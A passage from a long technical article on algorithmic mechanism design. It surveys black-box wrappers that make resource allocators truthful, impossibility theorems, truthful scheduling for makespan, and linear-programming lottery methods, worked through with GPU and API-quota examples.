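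Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier's theorem does not assume downward-closedness, and its wrapper has no access to the constraints. According to Gergatsouli and colleagues, Pass and Seth showed that telling the wrapper the constraints doesn't help, under the standard cryptographic assumption that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The assumption matters because a feasible plan can be much easier to recognize than to find, just as a password is easier to check than to guess.

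### Does knowing the prior help?

A known prior helps if the developer accepts Bayesian truthfulness, as ironing shows. A developer who wants honesty to be each agent's best strategy whatever its rivals report might still hope to preserve expected welfare under that prior, which is a weaker demand than preserving a worst-case guarantee.

Gergatsouli and colleagues proved that one broad family of truthful mechanisms cannot meet it. An allocator that uses lotteries is *maximal in distributional range* if, for every list of reports, it chooses the lottery with the highest expected welfare among all the lotteries it ever uses. This is maximal in range with lotteries in place of fixed plans, and suitable payments make such an allocator truthful. For any wrapper that always produces allocators of this kind in polynomial time, there is an original allocator and a prior for which the wrapper loses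 a factor of order n^(1/4) in expected welfare, even if it knows that the problem is downward-closed.

In an example with a hundred million agents, each agent either values compute at 1 or has no use for it. On average, 7,500 want it. The allocator serves everyone who wants compute unless more than 10,000 agents do, with one further exception. The exception depends on two secret groups, S and T, of 5,000 agents each, with 100 members in common. If the agents who want compute include more than 16 members of T but fewer than 200 members of S, the allocator serves nobody. This hardly ever happens, because typically at most one or two members of T want compute.

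Suppose the agents that want compute are exactly the members of T. The allocator serves none of them, because only 100 are in S. To serve more than 16 of them, the wrapper must find a run in which the allocator serves that many, and any such run includes at least 200 members of S. At least 100 of those are outside T, hidden among nearly a hundred million other agents. A random list of 10,000 agents contains, on average, about 0.5 members of S from outside T. The wrapper will therefore almost certainly fail to find such a run, and welfare will stay at 16 or less.

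Next, suppose the members of S want compute. The allocator serves all 5,000, including the 100 that also belong to T. If the wrapper did the same, its plan for S would be worth 100 to the members of T, while their own plan is worth at most 16. A wrapper that is maximal in distributional range must always use the most valuable plan in its range, so its plan for S can give the 100 shared members at most 16 units in total. Nothing in the input identifies those 100, so the wrapper has to cut the chance of running to about 16% for every member of S.

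The wrapper can't detect from an ordinary list whether the agents include a group like S, so it has to make the same cut on almost every list to guard against a very rare failure. The rigorous version of the argument has larger constants, so it guarantees a loss only when there are at least hundreds of millions of agents.

However, this allocator is already monotone. An agent that reports no need for compute never gets any, so it cannot lose anything by raising its report. The developer could have used the allocator unchanged, charged nothing, and had a truthful mechanism, so the whole loss comes from requiring more than truthfulness. Gergatsouli and colleagues take the result as a hint that wrappers for full truthfulness also fail, and they conjecture that they do, but their construction cannot prove it.

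### One client with many private values

When a client has many private values, a small change to the construction rules out ordinary truthfulness. The modified version replaces the agents with items, such as different virtual machines, and gives a single buyer a separate, independent value for each. Most items are worth nothing to the buyer, some are worth 1, and a few are worth much more (200 when there are a hundred million items).

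Suppose a buyer values every item in T at 200. As before, the wrapper can find at most about 16 of those items for it, worth 3,200. A buyer that values every item in S at 1 would get all 5,000 from the original allocator. That bundle includes 100 items from T, so it is worth 20,000 to the T buyer. To stop the T buyer from claiming to want S, the developer would have to charge at least 16,800 more for the S bundle than for the T bundle. But the S buyer values its whole bundle at only 5,000, so at that price it would claim to want T. Since no prices can keep both buyers truthful, the wrapper has to shrink the S bundle, and it has to shrink all of it because it can't identify the items the two groups share. The loss in expected welfare again grows like n^(1/4), where n is now the number of items.

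With a single buyer there are no rivals to average over, so full and Bayesian truthfulness are the same and the theorem covers both. The replica-surrogate method achieves Bayesian truthfulness for such a buyer, but it slows down as the number of possible types grows. When each of 30 items can have three values, a buyer has about 200 trillion possible types. Gergatsouli and colleagues conclude that no general wrapper can avoid this dependence on the number of types, even when the values are independent and so the prior is easy to write down.

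### What a developer can still hope for

Each theorem here shows that every wrapper fails on some allocator. None shows that a particular allocator can't be repaired, and many allocators, such as Roth's ranking rule, need no repair. The allocators in the proofs are also deliberately contrived. No engineer would write a scheduler like them, because they behave differently on one secret list out of 2⁴⁰⁰.

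Random tests can miss narrow dips, so a developer who can only run the allocator can't be sure it is harmless. A guarantee requires knowing more about either the allocator's code or the problem it solves.

Small markets are a partial exception, because the theorems concern how computation and losses grow with the number of agents. With thirty agents and only two permitted reports, it is practical to run the allocator on every possible list of reports and pick the best plan. At a millisecond per run, this takes a thousand processors about 18 minutes. The mechanism is maximal in range, so VCG payments make it truthful, and its welfare, measured by the reports, is never below the allocator's. But agents can express only two levels of value, and each extra agent doubles the work, so sixty agents would take the same processors about 36,000 years.

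The conjecture addresses the largest theoretical gap, which is whether a wrapper for single-parameter agents with a known prior can be fully truthful and keep at least a constant fraction of expected welfare. In their slides, Gergatsouli and colleagues credit Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier with the problem of strengthening Bayesian truthfulness to full truthfulness. In their paper, they ask whether a constant fraction is possible even for downward-closed problems, and note that earlier work by Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov already implies a wrapper that loses only a factor of order log n. If so, the n^(1/4) loss under the stricter condition cannot carry over to truthfulness itself in those problems, and a proof of the conjecture could show only a loss that grows no faster than log n there.

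As of December 2026, the question still appears to be open. The nearest recent result, in Qiu's *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026), concerns auctions in which bidders have private values for whole bundles of items and exchange messages over several rounds. One case is *gross substitutes*, where raising the price of one item never makes a bidder drop another. Honest bidders can then find the best division of m items with little communication, and VCG payments make honesty best as long as every rival behaves consistently with some set of values. Qiu requires honesty to be best even against rivals who don't, such as those who change their later messages to punish a bidder for an earlier one. Under that requirement, no deterministic mechanism can guarantee a constant fraction of the best welfare if it uses polynomial communication, never pays bidders and never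 leaves an honest bidder worse off. The loss grows at least as fast as (m/log m)^(1/7).

This limit is stronger than a limit on wrappers because it applies to every such mechanism, however the developer designs it. But it depends on bidders reacting to each other's messages. When each agent submits one number in a sealed report, every report is consistent with some value, so the two requirements are identical. Qiu's theorem therefore doesn't help answer the single-parameter question.

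## What changes if the aim is to finish all the work soonest?

A developer may also have to buy compute instead of handing it out. For example, it might rent machines from rival providers to run a large batch of jobs, such as a set of safety tests that is useful only once every test has run. It then wants to minimize the makespan, which is the time when the last machine finishes.

The agents now act for the providers. Job sizes are public, but only each provider knows how fast its machine is. A 20-unit job takes 20 hours on a machine of speed 1 and 40 hours on a machine of speed 0.5. If every machine costs its provider $1 an hour to run, each provider's only private information is its cost per unit of work, which is higher for slower machines.

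Monotonicity now means that reporting a machine as slower must never get it more work. The truthful payment to a provider for each unit of work is the highest cost it could have reported and still got that unit. Archer and Tardos show that honest providers are guaranteed not to lose money only if a machine's work falls toward zero quickly enough as its reported cost rises.

A common scheduling heuristic fails the monotonicity test. It assigns jobs from largest to smallest, each to the machine that would finish it first. In a version of Archer and Tardos's counterexample, the jobs are 20, 11 and 11 units, and a rival machine has speed 1. A provider that reports a speed of 1.1 gets the 20-unit job, and the rival gets the other two. If the provider reports 0.75, the rival gets the 20-unit job and the provider gets both small jobs. The provider then has 22 units of work, more than it got by reporting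 the higher speed.

### Why ironing makes the schedule worse

Ironing preserves welfare because welfare is a sum. Makespan is a maximum, and Hartline and Lucier give an example in which ironing increases it.

Ten one-unit jobs must run on five machines. Four machines have speed 2, and the fifth has speed 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the fifth reports 2, the allocator gives every machine two jobs, and the batch takes 1 hour. If it reports 1, the allocator gives six jobs to the first machine, one to the second and three to the fifth. The batch then takes 3 hours, although a better division would take 1.5. The average makespan is 2 hours.

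The fifth machine gets more work when it reports a lower speed, so ironing has to redraw its speed every time.

| True speed of the fifth machine | Speed passed to the allocator | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 1 | 3 hours |
| 1 | 2 | 2 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 3 hours |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average finishing time rises to 2.25 hours. The repair still reduces total running time, because the fifth machine runs for 1.875 hours on average instead of 2 and the average for the other four doesn't change. But when the wrapper reports a fast fifth machine as slow, the first machine still has six jobs to run, so the time saved on the fifth doesn't make the work finish sooner.

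This problem can grow with the number of machines. If a wrapper has a 5% chance of passing on the wrong speed for each of thirty machines, at least one speed is wrong in 79% of batches. A single overloaded machine is enough to delay the whole batch.

In this small example, the developer could ignore the fifth machine's report and always give every machine two jobs. This is truthful and gives an average makespan of only 1.5 hours. Hartline and Lucier therefore left open whether some other wrapper could preserve makespan in general. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* that none can, even if the developer asks only for Bayesian truthfulness and good average performance. In *Understanding Incentives*, Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2013) describe the unavoidable loss as a polynomial factor. So for single-parameter agents,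 a known prior is enough to repair any allocator that aims at welfare, but not every allocator that aims at a short makespan.

### What a redesigned scheduler can do

Archer and Tardos show that with unlimited computing time, a truthful mechanism can always find the fastest schedule. It only needs to break ties consistently, for example by comparing the machines' loads in a fixed order and choosing the schedule with the smaller load at the first difference. A machine that reports a lower speed then changes the schedule only if it would otherwise finish last, and in that case it gets less work.

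Finding the fastest schedule is NP-hard, so large batches need an approximation. Archer and Tardos designed one that is monotone on average:

1. Pick a deadline, and give each machine a bin that holds as much work as the machine could finish by then.
2. Sort the bins and the jobs from largest to smallest, and pour the jobs in. If a job doesn't fit in what is left of a bin, cut it and put the rest in the next bin.
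3. Use the shortest deadline for which all the jobs fit and every bin that receives a piece of a job could hold that whole job. No real schedule can beat this deadline.
4. Give each cut job to one of the two machines that hold its pieces, with probabilities equal to their shares.

With the three jobs above and a provider that reports a speed of 0.75, the shortest deadline is 24 hours. The rival's 24-unit bin holds the large job and 4 units of the next one. The provider's 18-unit bin holds the remaining 7 units of that job and all of the last one. The cut job therefore goes to the rival with probability 4/11 and to the provider with probability 7/11.

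| Provider's reported speed | Work under the common heuristic | Average work under Archer and Tardos's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A machine's average work is the amount of work in its bin. If a provider halves its reported speed, the deadline at most doubles, because doubling the deadline restores the provider's bin to its old size and enlarges all the others. The provider's bin therefore never grows and the others never shrink, so the provider cannot end up with more work.

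The schedule also finishes within three times the best possible makespan, whatever the random outcome. Each bin contains at most two cut jobs, and either would fit in the bin whole. Even if both go to that bin's machine, its load is at most three times the bin's size.

Giving each cut job to the faster of its two machines would guarantee a factor of 2 without randomness, but that rule isn't monotone. A provider that reports a slightly lower speed can lengthen the deadline, which enlarges other bins and shifts the jobs. A piece of a new job may then fall into the provider's bin, and the rule gives the provider the whole job. Archer and Tardos remark that their mechanism is peculiar in using randomness to achieve monotonicity rather than a better schedule. As a result, it is truthful only in expectation.

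The developer also has to pay providers more than their running costs to get honest reports. Archer and Tardos prove that, under their mechanism, total payments exceed those costs by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no single machine dominates the total speed. With only two machines, the extra payment can be large. Under the exact optimum, the provider with speed 0.75 runs the 20-unit job at a cost of $26.67. The truthful payment for each unit is the highest cost the provider could have reported and still received that unit: about $3.82 for 11 of the units and $1.55 for the other 9, or about $56 in total.

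### Matching the best scheduler without incentives

When the inputs are known to be accurate, schedulers can do better than a factor of 3 on this problem by using a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, a family of algorithms that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time that is polynomial for each fixed percentage. The known schemes were not monotone, though. In *Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents*, Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) trace this partly to the schemes searching different sets of schedules for different reported speeds. Their remedy resembles a maximal-in-range allocator, but it fixes less in advance.

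Before it receives any speed reports, the scheduler fixes a set of ways to divide the jobs into piles. Once it has the reports, it assigns the piles in each division by size, with the largest going to the fastest machine, the next largest to the next fastest, and so on. It then picks the division with the shortest makespan, breaking ties in a fixed order. With three jobs and two machines, there are only three possible divisions: 42 and 0 units, 31 and 11, or 22 and 20. As the provider's reported speed falls from 1.1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, its work falls from 22 units to 20, 11 and 0.

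The proof that this is always monotone has two cases. Suppose a provider reports a lower speed and its machine drops from third fastest to fifth.

- If the current division still gives the same makespan, the scheduler keeps it. The machine moves to a pile no larger than its old one.
- If the makespan of the current division rises, the delay must come from the machine that is now third, fourth or fifth, because no other position has become slower. Say it is the fourth. The scheduler's new choice cannot have a larger fourth pile than before, or it would be no improvement. The provider's new pile is the fifth, which is no larger than the new fourth pile, and its old pile was the third, which was no smaller than the old fourth pile. So its work has not increased.

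It is hard to find a set of divisions that is small enough to search quickly but always contains a nearly optimal one. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues treat jobs of similar size as equal and let the scheduler split a few jobs between machines. The scheduler then uses random draws to restore the real job sizes and assign each split job to a single machine. The guarantee of a nearly optimal finishing time holds for every draw, but honesty is an agent's best strategy only on average over the draws. Christodoulou and Kovács later gave a deterministic scheme under which honesty is always best.

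Unless P equals NP, no fast scheduler can have a better guarantee of this kind, even with honest inputs. So when each machine has one private speed, requiring truthfulness doesn't worsen the makespan that a fast scheduler can guarantee. In general, though, the developer can't get a truthful scheduler with this guarantee by putting a wrapper around somebody else's heuristic.

Truthfulness is more limiting for some other timing goals. Suppose some jobs are more urgent than others and the developer wants to minimize the weighted sum of their finishing times. Archer and Tardos prove that every truthful mechanism is then about 15% worse than the optimum in some cases, even with unlimited computing time. The best schedule may give a small urgent job to the fastest machine, but a monotone rule tends to give that machine the larger job.

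### Asking for a program with a different objective

Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg avoid the impossibility by requiring the algorithm to optimize the developer's objective plus a second term called *virtual welfare*. Their method needs a known prior and achieves Bayesian truthfulness for agents with any number of private values. In scheduling, virtual welfare adds a positive or negative amount to the objective for each job assigned to a machine. Roughly speaking, the wrapper uses these amounts to steer the algorithm away from assignments that would give a provider a reason to misreport its machine's type. The algorithm doesn't have to be monotone.

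The method works well for some goals. For example, a developer may want to maximize the smallest expected value among its agents, which is one measure of fairness. For this goal, Cai and colleagues need only an algorithm that maximizes a weighted sum over feasible allocations.

Makespan is harder because negative charges can bring the total close to zero, where a small mistake is a large relative error. *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2014) starts from batches for which it is NP-hard to tell whether the best makespan is 3 or at least 4. If the charges add up to −2.9 under every schedule, the best total is either 0.1 or at least 1.1, a factor of at least 11. With charges of −2.999, the factor is at least 1,000. So no fast algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio for makespan plus charges unless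 P equals NP.

Daskalakis and Weinberg relax the comparison instead. When they compare the algorithm's total with the best possible one, they count only half the makespan of the algorithm's own schedule but all of its charges. A known method for assigning jobs with costs meets this standard. The resulting mechanism runs in polynomial time, and its expected makespan is at most twice that of the best Bayesian truthful mechanism. It works even if every machine has a separate private running time for every job.

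For the developer, this is still a redesign of sorts. A scheduler that accepts only job sizes and speeds cannot take the charges as input, so the developer would have to extend it and then prove that the extended version meets the relaxed standard.

### Machines that are better at some jobs than others

Describing each machine by a single speed is often too simple. A chip that is fast at training may be slow at serving a model, and a provider may know this for each job while the developer doesn't. Theorists call machines whose relative speeds depend on the job *unrelated machines*. If the inputs are honest, an efficient algorithm can get within a factor of 2 of the best makespan. This guarantee gets much worse when the mechanism must be truthful with strategic providers and no prior.

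VCG payments give the simplest truthful mechanism. Each job goes to the machine that reports the shortest time for it, and the provider is paid according to the second-shortest time. This minimizes total running time but can put too much work on one machine. In an example slightly adapted from *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026), ten jobs each take 60 minutes on the first of ten machines and 61 minutes on the others. VCG gives all ten to the first machine and finishes in ten hours, although one job per machine would take 61 minutes. With n machines, VCG can take up to n times as long as the optimal schedule.

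In 1999, Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better worst-case ratio than n, however much computing time it uses. They proved only that the ratio is at least 2. Two decades of work raised this bound only to 3, according to *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026). Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács then proved a bound that grows with the square root of n, and in 2023 they proved the full conjecture.

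That left randomized mechanisms, for which the best general lower bound was 2 − 1/n for n machines, which is always below 2. In September 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved a lower bound of about 0.085(n − 1) in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*. It applies to mechanisms that pick at random from a finite or countable list of deterministic truthful ones. They also gave a universally truthful mechanism with a ratio close to n/2 when n is large, down from about 0.837n.

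The gap closed in November, when Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, proved with help from generative AI that every mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a ratio of at least (n + 1)/2. Wang and colleagues proved the same bound that month, as did Li. For a hundred machines, the lower bound rose from 1.99 to about 8.5 in September for the narrower class, and to 50.5 in November for all mechanisms that are truthful in expectation.

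Li's ten-machine version of the batch behind this bound has ten one-hour jobs. One can run in reasonable time only on the first machine, and each of the other nine can run either there or on one other machine, a different one for each job. The best schedule gives every machine one job and takes an hour. But a mechanism that assigns each job without regard to the others, and treats equally fast machines alike, gives each shared job to the first machine half the time. The first machine then has an expected load of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 hours, which is (n + 1)/2 for n = 10 machines.

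A scheduler that looks at the whole batch can detect that the first machine is overloaded. The hard part of the proof is showing that this information can't improve a truthful mechanism's ratio. Li transforms any truthful mechanism with a finite ratio into one whose ratio is no worse, but in which a machine's chance of getting a job depends only on the reported times for that job.

Li also found a polynomial-time mechanism that achieves exactly (n + 1)/2 for seven or more machines. The best ratio is about 1.506 for two machines and exactly 2 for three, and small gaps remain for four to six. Randomness can therefore roughly halve the worst-case loss from truthfulness on unrelated machines, but the loss still grows in proportion to the number of machines.

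These bounds apply when payments depend only on what providers report. Archer and Tardos mention that Nisan and Ronen also gave a mechanism that always finds the best schedule on unrelated machines, provided the developer can watch the jobs run and set payments afterwards. The mechanism has to compute an exact optimum, so it is slow for large batches. But a developer that rents machines can usually log how long each job took, and has little reason to set payments before seeing the logs.

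## What must the developer know about the problem for a repair to work?

The proofs that no general wrapper exists depend on the wrapper lacking information, such as which agents can run together. A developer usually has some of that information. Suksompong's wrappers use facts about the agents' values, which must be far apart or close together, while the methods below mostly use facts about the compute. All the methods below aim at welfare and need no prior. The first requires one fact about the problem, but the last requires new code.

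### Interchangeable agents

A problem is *symmetric* if any two agents can always swap what they get. Allocating API quota is usually symmetric, because if one agent can have 50,000 calls and another 40,000, the reverse is feasible too. Allocating compute to jobs of different sizes usually isn't, and neither is allocating quota that some agents may use only in certain regions.

*Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2011) gives a fully truthful wrapper for symmetric problems with single-parameter agents. The wrapper worsens the approximation ratio by a factor of only 1 + ε, for any ε the developer chooses. Of the methods that need no prior, this one comes closest to a true wrapper, because it assumes nothing about how the allocator works. Suksompong reports that Goel and co-authors had earlier built such a wrapper with a logarithmic loss.

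Symmetry leaves no secret groups to hide, because a plan that serves one group of 101 agents can serve any other 101. The wrapper only needs to learn which *amounts* are feasible together, and for that it can get by with a small set of simplified reports. A coarse version for thirty agents simplifies a list of reports in three steps:

1. Sort the reports from highest to lowest and divide them all by the highest, so that the list starts with 1.
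2. Round each number down to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, as far as 1/1,024. Replace anything smaller with zero.
3. Group the ranks as 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and 16–30, and raise every number in a group to the largest one in it.

These steps can produce only 1,365 different lists. Before any reports arrive, the developer runs the allocator on all of them and stores each result as a pattern of amounts, from largest to smallest, without agents' names. When the reports arrive, the wrapper matches each pattern to the agents by rank, so that the highest report gets the largest amount. It then picks the pattern with the highest total value. The set of possible plans doesn't depend on the reports, so the wrapper is maximal in range and VCG payments make it truthful.

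Suppose the stored patterns for three agents, in thousands of calls, are (80, 0, 0), (50, 40, 0) and (30, 30, 30), and the agents report values of $10, $8 and $3 per thousand calls. The patterns are worth $800, $820 and $630, so the wrapper picks the second. Without the first agent, the second could have received 80 thousand calls, giving the other agents $640 of value instead of $320. The first agent therefore pays the difference, $320, for calls worth $500. By the same calculation, the second agent pays $300 for calls worth $320.

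Simplifying the reports reduces welfare somewhat. Rounding down loses at most half of a plan's value, and dropping the tiny reports loses less than 3%. Raising reports within a group at most doubles a plan's apparent value. This is because it at most doubles the number of agents at or above any level, and the extra agents rank lower and get no more than those above them. Together, these changes worsen the ratio by a factor of at most about 4.1. Using steps of 1.25 instead of 2 would reduce this factor to about 1.6, but would take nearly 6 billion runs. At a millisecond each, a thousand processors could do them in about an hour and a half. The wrapper would then have to compare up to 6 billion patterns each time the market cleared. The number of runs is polynomial in the number of agents for any fixed accuracy, but the exponent rises quickly as the accuracy improves.

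The running example is symmetric. Agent A's 10-hour job and agent B's one-hour job can each run alone but not together, so the only useful pattern is to run one job. The wrapper gives the cluster to the agent with the higher report, so A wins whenever it reports more than B's $2. A third agent with another one-hour job would break the symmetry, because the two one-hour jobs can run together but neither can run with A's.

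Huang and colleagues also extended the method to agents with a small, fixed number of private values, but the extension either takes longer to run or has a larger loss. Removing the symmetry requirement altogether is harder. Under a standard complexity assumption, they construct problems that are neither symmetric nor downward-closed, where ordinary approximation algorithms outperform every fast maximal-in-range mechanism by an arbitrarily large constant factor.

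### Jobs that need particular machines

If each job needs a publicly known set of machines, the developer can wrap the allocator in an ascending auction, as described in *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov, 2009). Every agent's bid starts at $1, and the auction runs the allocator on these bids. Each loser must then double its bid or retire for good. The auction runs the allocator again on the new bids, but keeps the old winners if the new plan is worth less. It stops when every agent still bidding is a winner, and each winner pays its last bid.

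An agent that retires gets nothing, and an agent that stays in never pays more than it has agreed to. So whatever the others do, each agent's best strategy is to keep doubling its bid as long as the new bid doesn't exceed its true value.

In the running example, suppose ties go to B. Both agents start at $1 and B wins. A doubles to $2 and wins, B doubles to $2 and wins the tie, and A doubles to $4. B retires, and A pays $4. The outcome is now the same whether A's job is worth $9 or $15, because the bidding stops before it gets near the dip. If A's job is worth only $3, A has to retire at $2, and B's job runs instead.

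The guarantee is much weaker than for symmetric problems. If the allocator is always within a factor c of the optimum and the auction takes J rounds, the result is within a factor of 2Jc + 1 of the optimum. Agents that retire in a given round have bid at least half their true value, so the best plan for them alone is worth at most 2c times the final plan. Summing over the J rounds gives 2Jc, and the winners add the remaining 1.

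The number of rounds stays low because pairs of jobs conflict. Before each round ends, the auction adds any losing job that still fits, so a job that is still losing must share a machine with some winner. Those two jobs can never have won together, so in every earlier round at least one of them lost and doubled its bid. If the highest value is $1,024, each can double at most ten times, so there are at most 21 rounds. For an allocator that guarantees half the optimum, the bound is then a factor of 85. In general the loss grows with the logarithm of the highest value, and Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov prove that their wrapper does lose that much for some allocators.

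The auction also reproduces the allocator's mistakes. If B's job were worth $8, the bids would soon exceed the $12 cap, and the allocator would switch to ranking by value per hour. A could then lose with a job worth $100, because it would still be behind with a bid of $64 and couldn't double that bid again.

The argument about pairs doesn't cover a shared pool of GPUs. If thirty agents each want any one of 29 GPUs, no two of them conflict. Only one agent loses in each round, so it takes thirty rounds to get everybody from $1 to $2. Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov don't know whether welfare suffers in such cases. Their modified version handles agents that would accept any of several known sets of machines, and its loss grows with the square of the logarithm.

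### Allocators with an accuracy setting

A *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or FPTAS, is an allocator that lets the developer choose any error ε and returns a plan worth at least 1 − ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Dughmi and Roughgarden (2014), in *Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, point out that an FPTAS may not be even almost truthful at a small ε, whatever payments the developer adds. But they show how to make any FPTAS truthful in expectation if the problem is downward-closed and can be expressed as a moderate number of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run each job.

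The method relies on an earlier technique for turning an FPTAS into an exact algorithm that is fast on average when the values contain a little random noise. Noise makes near-ties between plans unlikely, so moderate accuracy is enough to identify the best one. Simply adding noise to the reports would ruin truthfulness, though, because the allocator would then maximize the wrong total.

Dughmi and Roughgarden get around this by adding noise to the plans as well. With d jobs, the mechanism draws a random number δᵢ between 0 and ε/d for each job and changes its value from vᵢ to

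(1 − ε)·vᵢ + (δᵢ/d)·(the sum of all values)

It finds the best plan for the changed values and carries it out with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it usually runs nothing, but occasionally runs a single job. Each job i in the plan adds δᵢ/d to every job's chance of being run alone.

In the running example, take ε = 10%, δ = 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B, and values of $15 and $2. A's changed value is 13.50 + 0.02 × 17 = $13.84, and B's is $1.97. The best plan for these changed values is to run A, so the mechanism runs A 90% of the time, makes A the single job another 2% of the time, makes B the single job 2% of the time, and leaves the cluster idle 6% of the time. This lottery's expected true welfare is 0.92 × 15 + 0.02 × 2 = $13.84, the same as the plan's changed value. The two are always equal, so finding the best plan for the changed values also finds the best lottery for the true ones. The random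 draws fix the set of lotteries before any reports arrive, so VCG payments work.

The method also covers agents with many private values. In one of Dughmi and Roughgarden's examples, jobs with deadlines share a single machine, and each agent has a private value for every job that finishes on time. Several firms paying for a common set of nightly tests would fit this example. The method is limited because many problems have no FPTAS. Allocating one pool of identical GPUs has one, but if each job needs a particular set of machines, fast algorithms generally can't guarantee even a constant-factor approximation.

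### Lotteries from a linear program

The next method works with much cruder allocators, but the developer has to know how their guarantee was proved. A *linear program* maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers can solve it quickly if fractional answers are allowed. A plan for filling ten GPUs could then include three quarters of a job. The best fractional plan is worth at least as much as the best plan that uses only whole jobs, and the largest possible ratio between their values is the *integrality gap*.

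Lavi and Swamy's *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming* requires an allocator that, for any values, returns a plan worth at least 1/α of the best fractional plan. Many approximation algorithms have been proven to do this. The mechanism solves the linear program exactly and divides every agent's share by α. It then finds a lottery over plans that can actually be carried out, which gives each agent exactly that reduced share on average.

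Roth's rule meets the condition with α = 2. It needs no repair, but using it as the example keeps the arithmetic simple. Jobs A, B and C need 2, 5 and 4 of the ten GPUs and are worth $400, $800 and $500. The best fractional plan runs all of A and B and three quarters of C, for a total of $1,575. Dividing each job's fraction by 2 gives the chances in the table.

| Job | Share in the best fractional plan | Chance of running | Price if it runs |
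|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | $125 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | $125 |
| C | 3/4 | 3/8 | $0 |

To find the lottery, the wrapper builds a list of real plans, adding to it until some lottery over the list gives the target shares. Suppose the list starts with only the plan that runs A and B. No lottery over this list can ever run C. If C were worth $1 and the others nothing, the target shares would be worth 3/8 of a dollar and the plan would be worth nothing. The wrapper runs the allocator on these made-up values, gets a plan that runs C, and adds it to the list. A lottery can then run A and B together half the time, C alone three eighths of the time and nothing one eighth of the time, which gives exactly the target shares.

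This search always finds a lottery over real plans that matches the target. If no such lottery existed, some made-up values would make the target worth more than every real plan. But the target is a fractional plan divided by α, and on those same values the allocator must return a real plan worth at least 1/α of the best fractional one, and therefore at least as much as the target. If any made-up values are negative, the wrapper sets them to zero and drops the corresponding jobs from the plan the allocator returns. Both dropping jobs and matching the shares exactly require the problem to be downward-closed.

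To set prices, the wrapper computes VCG payments for the fractional problem and divides them by α too. A and B each take up room that could have held the last quarter of C, which is worth $125, so each pays half of that, $62.50, on average, or $125 when its job runs. Because the linear program is solved exactly, VCG payments make honest reporting best in the fractional problem. Halving both the shares and the payments halves every agent's utility, so the same report remains best. For example, if C claims a value of $900, its chance of running rises from 3/8 to 1/2, but its average payment rises from nothing to $80, so its expected gain falls from $187.50 to $170.

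The lottery's expected welfare is $787.50, half of $1,575. This meets the guarantee but is a third less than the $1,200 Roth's rule gets on the same jobs. The method reduces welfare in every case to the level of the allocator's worst case, even when the allocator does well. A better proof would raise this figure. The true integrality gap for these three job sizes is only 1.4, and a developer who could rely on that gap, with an allocator that attains it, would get $1,125.

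The broken A and B allocator guarantees only a tenth of the best fractional plan's welfare, so α has to be 10. When A's job is worth $15, after the repair A would run 9% of the time and B 10%, for an expected welfare of $1.55, compared with $2 from the broken allocator.

Lavi and Swamy's search for made-up values uses the ellipsoid method, which is fast in theory but slow in practice. *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler, 2014) replaces it with a procedure that loses an extra factor of 1 + ε but needs a number of allocator runs that grows only quadratically. For single-parameter agents, Huang and colleagues observe that the relaxed problem needn't be a linear program, as long as it can be solved exactly, and that a lottery that gives an agent too much is easy to correct by sometimes cancelling that agent's job.

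A developer can use this method for jobs that need particular machines, for shared pools, and for clients with many private values. It fails for an allocator whose quality is known only from benchmarks, such as a trained neural network or a local search. It can also fail when the proof of the guarantee requires the agents' values to have some special structure, which the made-up values may lack.

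### Exact algorithms that are too slow

The exact table in the running example is monotone, and the developer capped it only because it gets too long. Briest and colleagues turn slow methods of this kind into fast monotone ones, but the developer would have to replace the fallback altogether.

Counting in larger units shortens the table, and the method stays monotone as long as the unit is fixed in advance. Hoefer and Schmand (2019) ask students to prove this in *Exercise Sheet 9*. A higher report never rounds to a lower number, and raising a report can only help the plans that include the agent. In the earlier example with jobs P to T, a fixed unit of $1 puts P's group at $12 when P reports $8 and at $13 when it reports $9, while the competing pair stays at $12.

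But no single unit suits every market. One-cent units make the table too long when jobs are worth millions, and $1,000 units round the value of small jobs down to zero, so Briest and colleagues use a series of units. Dughmi and Roughgarden explain that capping high reports keeps each table short, and that keeping the best of the resulting plans finds the right scale without first looking at the highest report. Keeping the best plan is safe here because each program finds an exact optimum for its rounded reports, so a losing agent can't improve the plan that leaves it out by raising its report.

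The resulting mechanism is fully truthful, uses no randomness and comes as close to the optimum as the developer likes. Briest and colleagues apply the method to knapsack problems and to scheduling with deadlines. *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2023) gives an equally accurate truthful mechanism for dividing identical units, such as API calls, among agents that would accept various amounts, provided that their possible valuations are *single-crossing*. Roughly, this means an agent with a higher private number gains more from every extra unit. The same paper also constructs an artificial objective for which a fast algorithm always gets half the optimum but no fast truthful mechanism guarantees any fixed share of it. These guarantees therefore depend on the goal being welfare.

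### Changing one step of the A and B allocator

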